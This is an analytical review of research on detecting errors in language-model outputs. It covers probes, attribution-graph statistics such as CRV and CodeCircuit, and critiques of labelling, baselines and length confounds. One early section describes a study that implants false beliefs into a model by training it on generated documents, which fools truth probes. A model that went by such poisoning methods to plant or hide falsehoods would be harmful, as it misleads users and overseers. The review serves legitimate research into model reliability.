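
### Learned falsehoods

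The objection is stronger when the model's weights favour the wrong answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training text, so the model may produce this error by the same recall process it uses for true facts about him.

They asked Llama 3 8B 12,293 factual questions, and sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject of the question. To measure this, they blocked attention to the subject's name and recorded how far the output distribution moved. If it moved more than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as coming from a learned association. They then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers, measured by AUROC:

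| Signal | Errors from learned associations | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Some of the resemblance comes from the sorting method, which selects errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention results, but found the same pattern when they corrupted the hidden states instead. The best probe also did better on these errors than the answer's probability did, so the hidden state held at least some information that the probability didn't.

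Learned associations accounted for only 16% of the errors overall, but for roughly three in ten errors about the most popular subjects. In that group, they made up 14% of all answers, and other errors made up 34%. A detector that works well on obscure names could therefore miss many of the mistakes that users are likely to see.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested the objection more directly in *Believe It or Not* by implanting falsehoods in a model. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on generated documents that supported a false claim, for example that cakes bake at 450°F. Probes trained to separate true from false statements then classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The main exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

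In a harder test on Llama 3.1 8B, Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to find implanted falsehoods. The probes found most of them but missed the most plausible, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Even the successes may overstate how well the model's internal computation distinguishes true claims from false ones, because the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have detected that difference instead.

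### Difficulty

A statistic can also predict errors well without containing any information about the particular answer. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions, of which a model gets 90 right, and 100 hard ones, of which it gets 30 right. A statistic that shows only whether a question is hard would be high for 70 of the 80 errors and for 30 of the 120 correct answers. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

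0.875 × 0.75 + ½ (0.875 × 0.25 + 0.125 × 0.75) ≈ 0.81

A statistic could look like a good error detector even if it gave the same score to a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tests whether correctness probes detect something about the model's state or only features of the question. Many test sets mix easy questions with questions about events after the model's training, so a probe can score well by detecting a recent year in the question. Kazei added obscure questions about earlier events and compared each probe with classifiers that used only the question's wording, subject area and a rough difficulty category. For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden state improved the accuracy of predicting correctness by only 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gain was 21 to 25 points on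 two public question sets. How much the hidden state adds beyond the question's features may therefore depend on the model.

### Tests that separate the explanations

If a statistic reflects only the question, it can't distinguish between two answers to that question. Researchers can test for this by sampling several answers to each question, pairing the right ones with the wrong ones, and computing the AUROC within pairs. The score should be above 0.5 if the execution-trace argument is right, and exactly 0.5 if the statistic reflects only the question's difficulty. They have to measure the statistic after the answers diverge, because the computation at the last token of the prompt is identical for both. They also have to control for length and confidence, which can differ between two answers to the same question.

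This test leaves out questions that the model always gets wrong, including those where it repeats a learned falsehood, because the model never gives a correct answer to pair with a wrong one. Researchers need to report those errors separately, as Cheang and colleagues recommend.

Another test measures incremental value. Researchers train a baseline classifier B on difficulty, length and confidence, train another with the statistic S added, and compare them on new questions:

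gain = AUROC(B + S) − AUROC(B)

All answers to a question must be in the same split, either training or test, or the classifier can learn which questions are hard. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) groups answers by prompt. The baseline must also measure difficulty well, or S could improve the prediction simply by measuring difficulty better. That improvement could still help decide which answers to check, but it wouldn't show that S had detected a faulty computation.

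The two tests can give different results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly. It found that hidden states from early in the reasoning did little to improve predictions across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a probe improved on a baseline built from text features. Both results concern hidden states, so neither shows that graph statistics would improve predictions.

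### Rival predictions about path length

Theory alone doesn't establish whether a long shortest path should predict an error. Such a path may mean that the model is ignoring the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues suggested, or that it worked through several steps. For example, to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic's researchers found this route in Claude 3.5 Haiku, along with direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the computation behind one correct answer can include both a short path and a longer one.

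In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe two ways a model can take the wrong route. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through artificial networks of linked items. Early in training, or with little data, the models followed memorised links even when the prompt's list of links omitted them, an error Dai and colleagues call path reuse. Later in training, the models sometimes compressed a route of several steps into a single nonexistent link, for example by going straight from David to Kim when the real route passes through John.

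These networks represent facts, whereas attribution graphs represent influences inside a model. If each step between facts uses its own features, compression predicts that the longest path in the graph is shorter for wrong answers. Path reuse predicts that, for wrong answers, the path from the supplied context to the output is long or missing, although the path from the question could still be short. CRV measures the shortest path from any text token, so it could miss this difference.

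Question difficulty has the opposite effect. If each step of a solution succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a two-step solution is right 90% of the time and a six-step solution 74%. Across different questions, answers with a longer longest path would then be wrong more often, even if they were wrong less often among answers to the same question.

| Measurement | Why it might go with errors | Why it might go with correct answers |
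|---|---|---|
| Long shortest path | The prompt has little influence on the output | The model worked through the steps without a shortcut |
| Long longest path | The question needs many steps, and any of them can fail | The model completed several steps of reasoning |

Like density, the longest path depends on graph size, so a fair test of either prediction needs graphs of similar size.

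## Reasoning steps in arithmetic, logic and school mathematics

Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on three kinds of problem for which they could label each step of a solution as right or wrong. They posted the study in October 2025 and later presented it as a talk at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. The organisers cut peer review short that year because of a security flaw in the review system. They returned all scores to their values before the authors' replies, froze the discussion and asked new area chairs to judge how it would have ended (ICLR, 2026). They found that acceptances still followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years.

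### The problems

Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version of Llama trained to follow instructions. It writes out its reasoning step by step before giving an answer, which is called chain of thought. Existing public collections of labelled reasoning steps contain only text. Building an attribution graph requires the computation that produced the text, so the researchers had the model write new solutions.

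The arithmetic problems are expressions such as (7*((5+9)+7)), built from single-digit integers with addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Boolean problems combine True and False using "and", "or" and "not". Both kinds have 3, 5, 7 or 10 operators. There are 10,000 different expressions of each kind at each length, except for Boolean expressions with three operators, where fewer than 10,000 are possible. The third set is the test portion of GSM8K, a public collection of school word problems.

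| Data | Steps kept | Share wrong | Wrong steps, roughly | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 250 | 98% with 3 operators, 78% with 10 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 1,870 | 95% with 3 operators, 53% with 10 |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 580 | 76% |

### Labelling the steps

A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, judged whether each step was correct. Its prompt included the problem, the correct final answer and the earlier steps. For the arithmetic and Boolean problems, Zhao and colleagues added a second check. After each step, they asked the smaller model to write the remaining expression. If the problem is (3+5)*2 and the first step is 3+5=8, the model should write 8*2. A program then evaluated both expressions and marked the step wrong if their values differed. Zhao and colleagues kept a step only if the judge and the program agreed.

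The program can miss an error when the wrong expression happens to have the right value. This is probably more common in the Boolean problems, where there are only two possible values.

They also discarded every step after the first wrong one in a solution. For example, in one Boolean solution, the model drops a pair of parentheses in its second step, which changes the order of operations. Some of its later steps are valid for the altered expression but useless for the original one, so labeling them right or wrong would be arbitrary.

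To check the judge, four of the authors labelled about 700 steps from 100 expressions, a sample in which they had deliberately included extra errors. They agreed with each other on 87.3% of steps and with the judge on 84.1%. These figures look high, but most steps are correct, so two people who labelled nearly everything "correct" would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

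κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The kappa was 0.42 between humans and 0.26 between humans and the judge. Humans and the judge agreed 84.1% of the time, but a kappa of 0.26 implies that they would have agreed about 78.5% of the time by chance. Most of the disagreements were about steps that followed an earlier error, and the final data exclude those steps, so the labels used to train CRV are probably better than 0.26 suggests. However, Zhao and colleagues give no kappa for the shortened solutions or for GSM8K, where the judge was the only source of labels. They do say they reviewed a substantial subset of the GSM8K labels by hand.

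### Missing errors and surplus errors

Simple arithmetic on the published totals shows that the labels differ from the model's actual errors in ways Zhao and colleagues don't quantify.

At the reported accuracies, the model would get about 9,250 of the 40,000 arithmetic expressions wrong. Each wrong answer should come from a solution with at least one wrong step, yet the final data contain only about 1,870 wrong steps. For Boolean expressions, the model should give at least 3,900 wrong answers, but the data contain only about 250 wrong steps. Most of the faulty solutions therefore have no wrong step in the final data, presumably because the judge and the program disagreed about those steps and they were removed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement rule is more likely to remove ambiguous errors. The remaining errors may be unusually clear, in which case CRV's scores on these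 two datasets would overstate how well it finds the model's errors in general.

GSM8K has the opposite problem. The model solved 1,000 of the 1,319 problems in the test set (75.82%) and failed on 319. Since each solution ends at its first wrong step, the 580 wrong steps should come from 580 different solutions. So about 260 solutions, or 45% of those with a step marked wrong, must have reached the right answer. The model may have corrected some of its mistakes, and others may not have affected the result. The judge may also have marked many correct steps as wrong.

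If so, CRV's measured score could be too low or too high. If all 260 of these labels are mistakes and CRV ranks the mislabelled steps no differently from other correct steps, its measured AUROC of 0.70 would correspond to about 0.86 on the real errors. But if the judge tends to reject steps with a certain style or length, CRV may have learned to predict which steps the judge rejects rather than which steps are wrong.

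### Main results

CRV's classifier uses gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by earlier trees. Zhao and colleagues trained it on a random 80% of the arithmetic and Boolean steps and tested it on the other 20%. They don't say how they divided the GSM8K steps.

The table gives the AUROC for CRV and several competing methods. The first three competing methods use only logits, and the fourth measures how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. The nonlinear probe's result comes from the conference poster by Zhao and colleagues.

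| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token probability | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Logit entropy | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Energy | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Chain-of-Embedding (complex version) | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Linear probe | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| CRV | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

CRV scores highest on all three datasets, ahead of the next-best method by 0.17 on Boolean steps, 0.16 on arithmetic and 0.08 on word problems.

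Energy, the best competitor on arithmetic and GSM8K, is −ln Σ exp(zᵢ), where the zᵢ are the logits. It uses information about the overall size of the logits, which the softmax removes. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities and entropy as logits of 14, 12 and 10, but their energies are −4.1 and −14.1. Energy takes almost no extra computation, and on arithmetic it closes half the gap between entropy and CRV.

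The Boolean result is imprecise because the test set, a fifth of the data, contains only about 50 errors. If the steps are treated as independent, CRV's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.84. The best competitor's score of 0.59 is well below that range, so CRV's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain. On arithmetic, with about 370 test errors, the interval is only about ±0.02. If Zhao and colleagues also tested on a fifth of GSM8K, they had about 115 errors and an interval of 0.65 to 0.76, so CRV's lead of 0.08 over energy could partly be due to chance.

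### False alarms

An AUROC of 0.92 sounds close to perfect, but CRV would still produce a lot of false alarms if it had to catch nearly every error. On arithmetic, its FPR@95 is 0.371. Out of 10,000 steps, 120 are wrong and 9,880 are correct. With the threshold set to catch 95% of errors, CRV finds 114 of the 120 and also flags

9,880 × 0.371 ≈ 3,660

correct steps. Only about 3% of the flagged steps are wrong, or one in 33. The best competitor on this measure, Chain-of-Embedding, would flag about 6,260 correct steps, so CRV avoids about two-fifths of the false alarms.

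False alarms also accumulate over a solution. If CRV flags each correct step with probability 0.371, and the flags are independent, a correct four-step solution has a 16% chance of having no flagged steps.

On GSM8K, CRV has an FPR@95 of 0.796, meaning that the threshold that catches 95% of errors also flags 79.6% of correct steps. In 10,000 steps containing 660 errors, CRV would catch 627 of the errors and flag about 7,440 correct steps, for a precision of about 8%. Checking steps at random would find an error 6.6% of the time, so CRV hardly helps at this threshold.

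The precision on arithmetic depends on the low error rate in the filtered data. If the missing wrong steps were put back and CRV detected them as well as the others, about 5.7% of steps would be wrong and the precision would rise to about 13%. CRV might detect them less well, though, since they are probably more ambiguous.

CRV is better at finding some of the errors than at finding all of them. Its AUPR on arithmetic is 0.289, or 24 times the base rate of 0.012, so the steps it ranks as most likely to be wrong contain far more errors than a random selection does. On GSM8K, its AUPR is 0.143, about twice the base rate. CRV could therefore help someone who has time to check only a few arithmetic steps, although a calculator could check most of those with less computation.

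### Which statistics matter

Zhao and colleagues retrained the classifier on the arithmetic steps with one family of graph statistics removed at a time, to find out which statistics it relied on.

| Statistics used | AUROC | AUPR | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three families | 0.925 | 0.289 | 0.371 |
| Without global statistics | 0.896 | 0.244 | 0.445 |
| Without node statistics | 0.883 | 0.233 | 0.491 |
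| Without topological statistics | 0.909 | 0.268 | 0.392 |

The topological statistics, such as density, centrality and shortest path, mattered least. Removing all of them lowered the AUROC by only 0.016. This fits poorly with the execution-trace argument that faulty reasoning changes the shape of the graph, and with Zhao and colleagues' expectation that the shortest path from text to output would be especially informative. How strongly features activate and how much they influence the output appear to matter more than how they connect.

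The three families overlap, however. A denser graph has more edges per node, which may also affect the average influence of its nodes, so when one family is removed, the classifier could recover some of the lost information from the other two. The table shows what each family adds to the others, but not how well the topological statistics would do alone. Zhao and colleagues don't report the same test for Boolean steps or GSM8K.

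Without the global statistics (the top token's probability, the logit entropy and the total number of active features), CRV still had an AUROC of 0.896, far above energy's 0.76. This is the study's best evidence that the graph contributes something, because it means the next-token confidence among CRV's inputs can't account for most of its lead on arithmetic.

### Changing the classifier

The choice of classifier makes a moderate difference. Zhao and colleagues trained two alternatives on the same statistics: logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many separately trained decision trees.

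| Classifier | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

On GSM8K, the simplest method, logistic regression, had the best AUROC, so a weighted sum of the graph statistics captures what distinguishes the steps marked wrong. On arithmetic, however, interactions between the statistics seem to help at the top of the ranking. The random forest had an AUPR of 0.437, compared with 0.115 for logistic regression, although their AUROCs differed by only 0.035. It also lowered the FPR@95 to 0.306, which would mean about 3,020 false alarms in 10,000 steps instead of 3,660.

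The Boolean scores are less stable. The random forest had the lowest AUROC of the three, but its AUPR, 0.045, was more than four times that of gradient boosting. Its FPR@95 was 1.00, so catching 95% of the errors required flagging every step. The test set has only about 50 errors, so AUPR depends heavily on where a few of them rank.

### Evidence available before the step

When Zhao and colleagues built the graphs just before each step instead of at its end, the AUROC on arithmetic fell from 0.925 to 0.860. CRV therefore kept about 85% of its improvement over guessing even before the model had written the step, and it still beat every competing method, all of which had access to the completed step.

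The graph before a step can't contain the faulty operation, but it could reflect the difficulty of the next operation, the state of the model's planning, or how far the solution has progressed. On Boolean steps, the AUROC rose from 0.687 before the step to 0.759 after it, while on GSM8K it stayed at 0.70. The graph after the step did better in only five of the nine comparisons (three measures on each of three datasets), and three of those five are on arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe its advantage as clear and consistent.

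The improvement on arithmetic is the part of the result that best fits the execution-trace argument. But the later graph also includes the text of the step, with its numbers, operation and length, so the extra 0.065 could come from a trace of the error or from more information about which calculation the model had attempted.

### Difficulty and the number of operators

Zhao and colleagues partly controlled for difficulty by reporting the arithmetic results separately for expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators. They left out expressions with 3 operators because the model made too few errors on them. CRV clearly outperformed the other methods at all three lengths, and its AUROC stayed fairly stable.

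This is useful evidence because if CRV could detect only how many operators an expression had, its AUROC would be about 0.5 within each group. AUPR generally rose with the number of operators for all methods, as it would anyway when errors become more common.

Steps within a group still differ in difficulty. In one example, the model first multiplies 9 by 6 and later multiplies −9 by 54. The second calculation is harder, and this is visible in the text of the step. A classifier could use the operation, the size of the numbers and the minus signs to predict errors without access to the model. Zhao and colleagues don't report such a baseline, so they control for the difficulty of the whole expression but not of each step.

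### Were the competitors strong enough?

Most of the competing methods compute a score from a fixed formula, without training, whereas CRV learns from thousands of labelled steps of the same kind as those in the test. The probes are the only competitors in the main comparison that also learn from labels, and their AUROCs are surprisingly low, between 0.53 and 0.56.

Probes on other tasks have scored much higher, including 0.775 on medical answers and 0.881 on code that the model had not yet written. The choice of layers suggests that something went wrong, though reasoning steps may also be harder. Zhao and colleagues trained a probe on each layer and chose the best using a small validation set. For both Boolean steps and GSM8K, they chose layer 0, the token embeddings, for both the linear and nonlinear probes.

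At that layer, the model hasn't computed anything yet. Each token has a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the words around it, and the probes use the average of these vectors over the step. This average records little more than which tokens appear in the step. It is the same for "7 − 2" and "2 − 7", and it contains no information about the original problem. If this was the best layer, nothing the model computed helped the probes. It seems more likely that the probes failed to learn, or that the validation set was too small to identify a good layer. A linear probe has 4,096 weights, and the Boolean training data contain only about 200 errors.

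Averaging may also have hidden the relevant information. CRV's graph starts from a prediction at one token and traces it back through the text, while the average gives every token in the step equal weight. Zhao and colleagues tried a probe on the last token and found it slightly worse. They don't report combining several tokens or layers, or including the previous steps in the probe's input.

Logistic regression on graph statistics reached 0.74 to 0.90, against 0.53 to 0.56 for logistic regression on hidden states. CRV's lead over the probes therefore doesn't depend on its more flexible classifier. The graph statistics may present the information in a form that is much easier to learn from, with 55 inputs instead of 4,096. But a properly tuned probe might close much of the gap.

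The confidence scores are also at a disadvantage because, by Zhao and colleagues' description, the methods based on logits use only the last token of each step. For example, in the expression (7*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly computes 5+9=14 but then multiplies 7 by 14 when it should first add 7 to 14. It makes this mistake near the start of the step, when it chooses to multiply. By the end of the step, it may be very confident that 7 times 14 is 98, which is correct. Entropy averaged over the step, or its highest value at any token in the step, would be a fairer baseline. So would a classifier trained on all the output scores together, since CRV's classifier combines 55 inputs.

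### Steps from the same problem in training and test data

Zhao and colleagues say they split the arithmetic and Boolean data at random, and they don't mention keeping the steps of each problem together. The overview of their released code recommends a library for training the classifier but doesn't describe a split. If they assigned steps individually, most problems would have steps in both the training and test data. The arithmetic data have about four steps per expression. With four steps and an 80% training share, a test step would have a 99% chance of having at least one other step from its expression in the training data.

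This kind of overlap often inflates a detector's score, but it may have little effect here. Each solution has at most one wrong step, so when that step is in the test data, all the solution's steps in the training data are labelled correct. A classifier that recognised the problem and repeated the labels it had seen would rate the wrong step as probably correct, which would lower its AUROC.

A different kind of overlap between training and test data could raise CRV's score. Different expressions can lead to the same calculation, especially when they start from single-digit numbers, and the model may make the same mistake each time. In another published case, it treats the minus sign in (−(5+(4*9))) as a subtraction from −1 and gets −42 instead of −41. If that mistake occurs in many expressions, a random split would put some instances in the training data and others in the test data. The score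 would then show that CRV can recognise familiar mistakes, but it would be weaker evidence that CRV can recognise new ones. Splitting the data by type of mistake would test this. Zhao and colleagues do test the classifiers across the three datasets, and performance drops sharply.

### Does CRV measure length on GSM8K?

The conference poster by Zhao and colleagues shows how five graph statistics differ between correct and incorrect steps on GSM8K. All five differences are statistically significant, but with thousands of steps even small differences can be significant. Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within a group, is more informative.

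If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, d can be converted to the AUROC of a detector that uses only that statistic:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The AUROCs in the last column come from this formula; Zhao and colleagues don't report them.

| Statistic | Cohen's d | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Total active features | 0.855 | 0.73 |
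| Feature nodes left after pruning | 0.719 | 0.69 |
| Mean node influence | 0.662 | 0.68 |
| Graph density | 0.600 | 0.66 |
| Mean edge weight | 0.529 | 0.65 |

The total number of active features has the largest effect, which implies an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for gradient boosting on all 55 statistics. The conversion from effect to AUROC could be off by a few hundredths because the distributions may be skewed, but this count alone seems to predict the GSM8K labels about as well as the full classifier.

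As explained earlier, this total probably measures the length of the text, at 4,096 active features per token. The totals on the poster's chart support this reading. They run from about 0.5 million to 2 million, which corresponds to texts of about 120 to 490 tokens, a plausible range for a school word problem and a partly written solution. The totals also show that Zhao and colleagues counted the features before limiting the size of the graph. A nearly identical list of statistics from He and colleagues also defines the total on the original graph, before pruning.

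Length might predict errors on GSM8K for ordinary reasons. Longer problems tend to be harder. The judge is also instructed to count introductory phrases, such as "Let's solve this step by step", and accurate restatements of the problem as correct. Many of these come at the start of a solution, when the text is still short. If a quarter of the correct steps contained no calculation and every wrong step contained one, a detector that only checked for a calculation would have an AUROC of 0.25 + 0.75/2 ≈ 0.63, the same as the best competitor in the main table.

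The probes' inputs did not contain this information at the layer chosen for GSM8K. Llama's token embeddings don't encode a token's position, and averaging over the step removes any trace of how much text came before it. Part of CRV's lead over the probes may therefore come from information about the length of the text.

Comparing steps within the same solution wouldn't remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues cut each solution at its first wrong step, so the wrong step always comes last and has more text before it than any correct step in that solution. A detector that only counted the preceding tokens would correctly rank every pair of correct and wrong steps from the same solution. A fair test would have to compare steps with similar amounts of preceding text, or sample several solutions to each problem and compare them at the same point.

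Zhao and colleagues' plots don't show which explanation is right either. They compressed all 55 statistics to two dimensions and found that wrong steps form a dense group inside the wider spread of correct ones. They call the region occupied only by correct steps a "zone of computational integrity" and suggest that many errors are near misses. But wrong steps are rare, and a small random sample of correct steps would also cluster where the points are densest and leave the edges empty. A plot with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps would show whether the zone is real.

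Length is a less likely explanation for the arithmetic result, because CRV kept an AUROC of 0.896 without the total number of active features and still outperformed competing methods among expressions with the same number of operators. Other statistics may still vary with length, and these tests don't control for the difficulty of the individual calculation. A baseline that included the number of tokens so far, the operation and the size of the numbers would show how much of the arithmetic score depends on the graph.

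## Generated code, answers from retrieved documents, and questions about images

Arithmetic and logic problems need only a few operations, and a program can check each step. Three studies from 2026 apply graph statistics to outputs closer to what people ask of a language model. He and colleagues judge lines of code. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies answers given after a search system has added documents to the prompt. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) studies answers to questions about images.

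| | Code | Retrieved documents | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
| Data | 1,447 lines of Python, 3,126 of Java, 3,423 of C++ | 1,000 answers from each of three question sets | 150 answers |
| Share wrong | 18%, 38% and 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Labels | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5 |
| Statistics | Nearly the same list as CRV | Six, plus a neural network that reads the graph | Five |
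| Baseline | Eight confidence and hidden-state scores | The model's own yes-or-no verdict | Guessing |
| Result | AUROC 0.80, 0.68 and 0.72; best baselines 0.51, 0.58 and 0.59 | Average accuracy 11.5% higher | AUROC 0.68 |

All three used another language model to label the outputs, and none compared its detector with a trained probe.

### Lines of code

CodeCircuit, a detector by He et al., builds a graph for each line of code and uses gradient boosting, as CRV does. He et al. had Gemma 2 2B solve tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, and translations of the same tasks into Java and C++. Zheng Zhao is first author on the arithmetic study and a coauthor on this one, so it isn't an independent replication.

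One addition to CRV's statistics is the ratio of error-node to feature influence, mentioned earlier:

η = Σ |weights of edges leaving error nodes| / Σ |weights of edges leaving features|

If the edges leaving error nodes have weights of 0.5 and −0.3, and those leaving features have weights of 1.2 and −0.4, the ratio is 0.8/1.6 = 0.5. The ratio counts only direct edges, so a strong edge into a feature that hardly affects the output counts as much as an equally strong edge into the output itself.

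He and colleagues suggest using the ratio to diagnose bugs, but they don't report an AUROC for it alone. Their appendix lists the total and mean influence of error nodes among the classifier's inputs, but not the ratio, so their results don't show whether the ratio is useful.

CodeCircuit beats the baselines by a large margin on Python and by a smaller one on the other two languages. But the eight baselines provide fewer than eight distinct signals. Perplexity is usually averaged over many tokens, yet its AUROC is almost identical to that of the highest token probability in all three languages, as it would be if both used a single token. The AUROCs of entropy and a method called CoT-Kinetics also match almost exactly. As with the arithmetic steps, confidence averaged over the whole line would be a fairer baseline.

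False alarms remain common. Catching 95% of the wrong lines means flagging between 78% and 81% of the correct ones.

### Do the code labels follow the line number?

MBPP comes with unit tests, but He and colleagues got their labels from GPT-4o. They prompted it to mark the first line that violates the task's requirements, and every line after it, as wrong. Zhao and colleagues had instead discarded the steps after the first error.

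In one example, Gemma writes a binary search with `high = mid` instead of the correct `high = mid - 1`. Under the prompt's rule, the last line, `return low`, counts as wrong in the faulty program and right in the corrected one, even though it is identical in both.

Wrong lines therefore tend to come late in a program, so a detector could do well using only a line's position. The table estimates how well, assuming that every program has ten lines and that a faulty program's first error is equally likely to be on any of them. The share of faulty programs is chosen to match the published error rates.

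| Language | Lines marked wrong | AUROC of line number alone (calculated) | AUROC of CodeCircuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18% | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Java | 38% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| C++ | 33% | 0.72 | 0.72 |

These examples are hypothetical, and the line number would be almost useless if most faulty programs went wrong on their first line. But the examples show that the Java and C++ results could arise even if the graphs contained no information about errors beyond the line number. The Python result is harder to explain this way.

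The graph statistics probably reflect the line number, because the number of active features grows as the text gets longer. In the data that He and colleagues plot, the number of active features differs between correct and wrong lines with a Cohen's d of 0.50. That implies an AUROC of about 0.64 by the conversion used earlier for GSM8K.

The labelling rule might also help explain why CodeCircuit does better on longer programs. On Python, its AUROC rises from about 0.80 for 10-line programs to nearly 0.92 for 30-line programs, which He and colleagues attribute to richer internal activity. But longer programs probably fail more often, and in the calculation above, the line number alone gives an AUROC of 0.83 if every program contains an error. The long programs may be unusual too, because He and colleagues skipped prompts of more than 550 characters. If that limit includes the code written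 so far, a 30-line program averages fewer than 19 characters per line.

He and colleagues don't describe how they divided the lines into training and test data. If lines from one program ended up in both, the classifier could have recognised the program and copied the label of a neighbouring line. Unlike in the arithmetic data, this would raise the score, because wrong lines come in runs. The split may not have been purely random. Baselines close to guessing have AUPRs of at least 0.25 on Python, although only 18% of all the Python lines are wrong, so the test data probably contain a higher proportion of wrong lines than the rest. Splitting by program could easily produce this difference.

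The two studies also disagree about how correct and wrong outputs are arranged when all the statistics are reduced to two dimensions. He and colleagues report that correct lines form a dense group inside the wider spread of wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse, yet He and colleagues describe their result as consistent with that earlier finding.

### Code graded by unit tests

Later studies of code avoid the labelling problem by running the programs. *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph from a model's attention weights instead of from traced influences. Each token is a node, and stronger attention makes a shorter edge. The method first connects the prompt tokens to one another, then adds the other edges from shortest to longest and records when the generated tokens join the prompt. If they join late, the code is only loosely connected to the task.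 A gradient boosting classifier uses this measure from every attention head, along with a similar one based on loops in the graph.

The AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 across five models of about 7 billion parameters and three collections of Python tasks. All solutions to a given problem were on the same side of the split between training and test data. Predicting from the length of the prompt or the length of the code alone gave an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.62, so length can't account for most of the result.

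Voronkova and colleagues also tested whether the scores could pick the best of several solutions to one problem. With DeepSeek-Coder on one collection, 57% of the programs chosen by score passed their tests, compared with 39% of those chosen at random. With another model, Magicoder, the share rose only from 73% to 74%. A statistic that measured only the problem's difficulty would give no improvement, because it would be the same for every solution. Choosing by code length could still improve on random choice, because solutions to the same problem differ in length, but Voronkova and colleagues didn't test this.

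This is better evidence than CodeCircuit's that a graph contains information about correctness, but it is about attention graphs. Other detectors that were trained on attention maps but didn't use this measure of connection usually scored within about five points of the one that did, and occasionally scored higher.

A trained probe might also match CodeCircuit without any graph. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked two larger models whether their own programs were correct and trained a probe on the hidden state just before the answer. On Python, Java and C++ programs labelled by tests, the probe's average AUROC was 0.88 for one model and 0.86 for the other, compared with 0.76 and 0.70 for the probability of "yes". These figures aren't directly comparable with CodeCircuit's, because they are for whole programs written by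 different models, but they show why the lack of a probe comparison matters.

Much of that success came from recognising hard problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only solutions to the same problem, the trained methods scored between 0.69 and 0.78 for gpt-oss-20b and lower for Qwen3-Coder. The paper by He and colleagues does not include this comparison.

Detecting a deliberately inserted bug may be a different task from ranking candidate solutions. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, made pairs of programs that differed only by a small bug, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. On one collection, a direction in the hidden states distinguished the correct program from the buggy one with high accuracy, but it didn't work for ranking candidate solutions to the same tasks.

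### Answers from retrieved documents

Guo and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, three collections of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The model received a fixed amount of retrieved text and wrote out its reasoning before answering. They kept 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each collection.

They build coarser graphs than CRV's, with tokens as nodes, by tracing influences between features and adding them up for each pair of tokens. They compute six statistics: the longest directed path, the average number of edges per node, density, the shares of two patterns among groups of three nodes, and the highest PageRank. PageRank gives a node a high score if it receives edges from other high-scoring nodes, so a high maximum means one token acts as a hub.

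On all three collections, the longest path was longer in the graphs of correct answers than in those of incorrect answers. The graphs of correct answers also had more edges per node, higher density, fewer groups of three unconnected nodes and a lower maximum PageRank. Guo and colleagues conclude that correct answers come from deeper and more evenly distributed reasoning. They found similar differences with Qwen3 8B.

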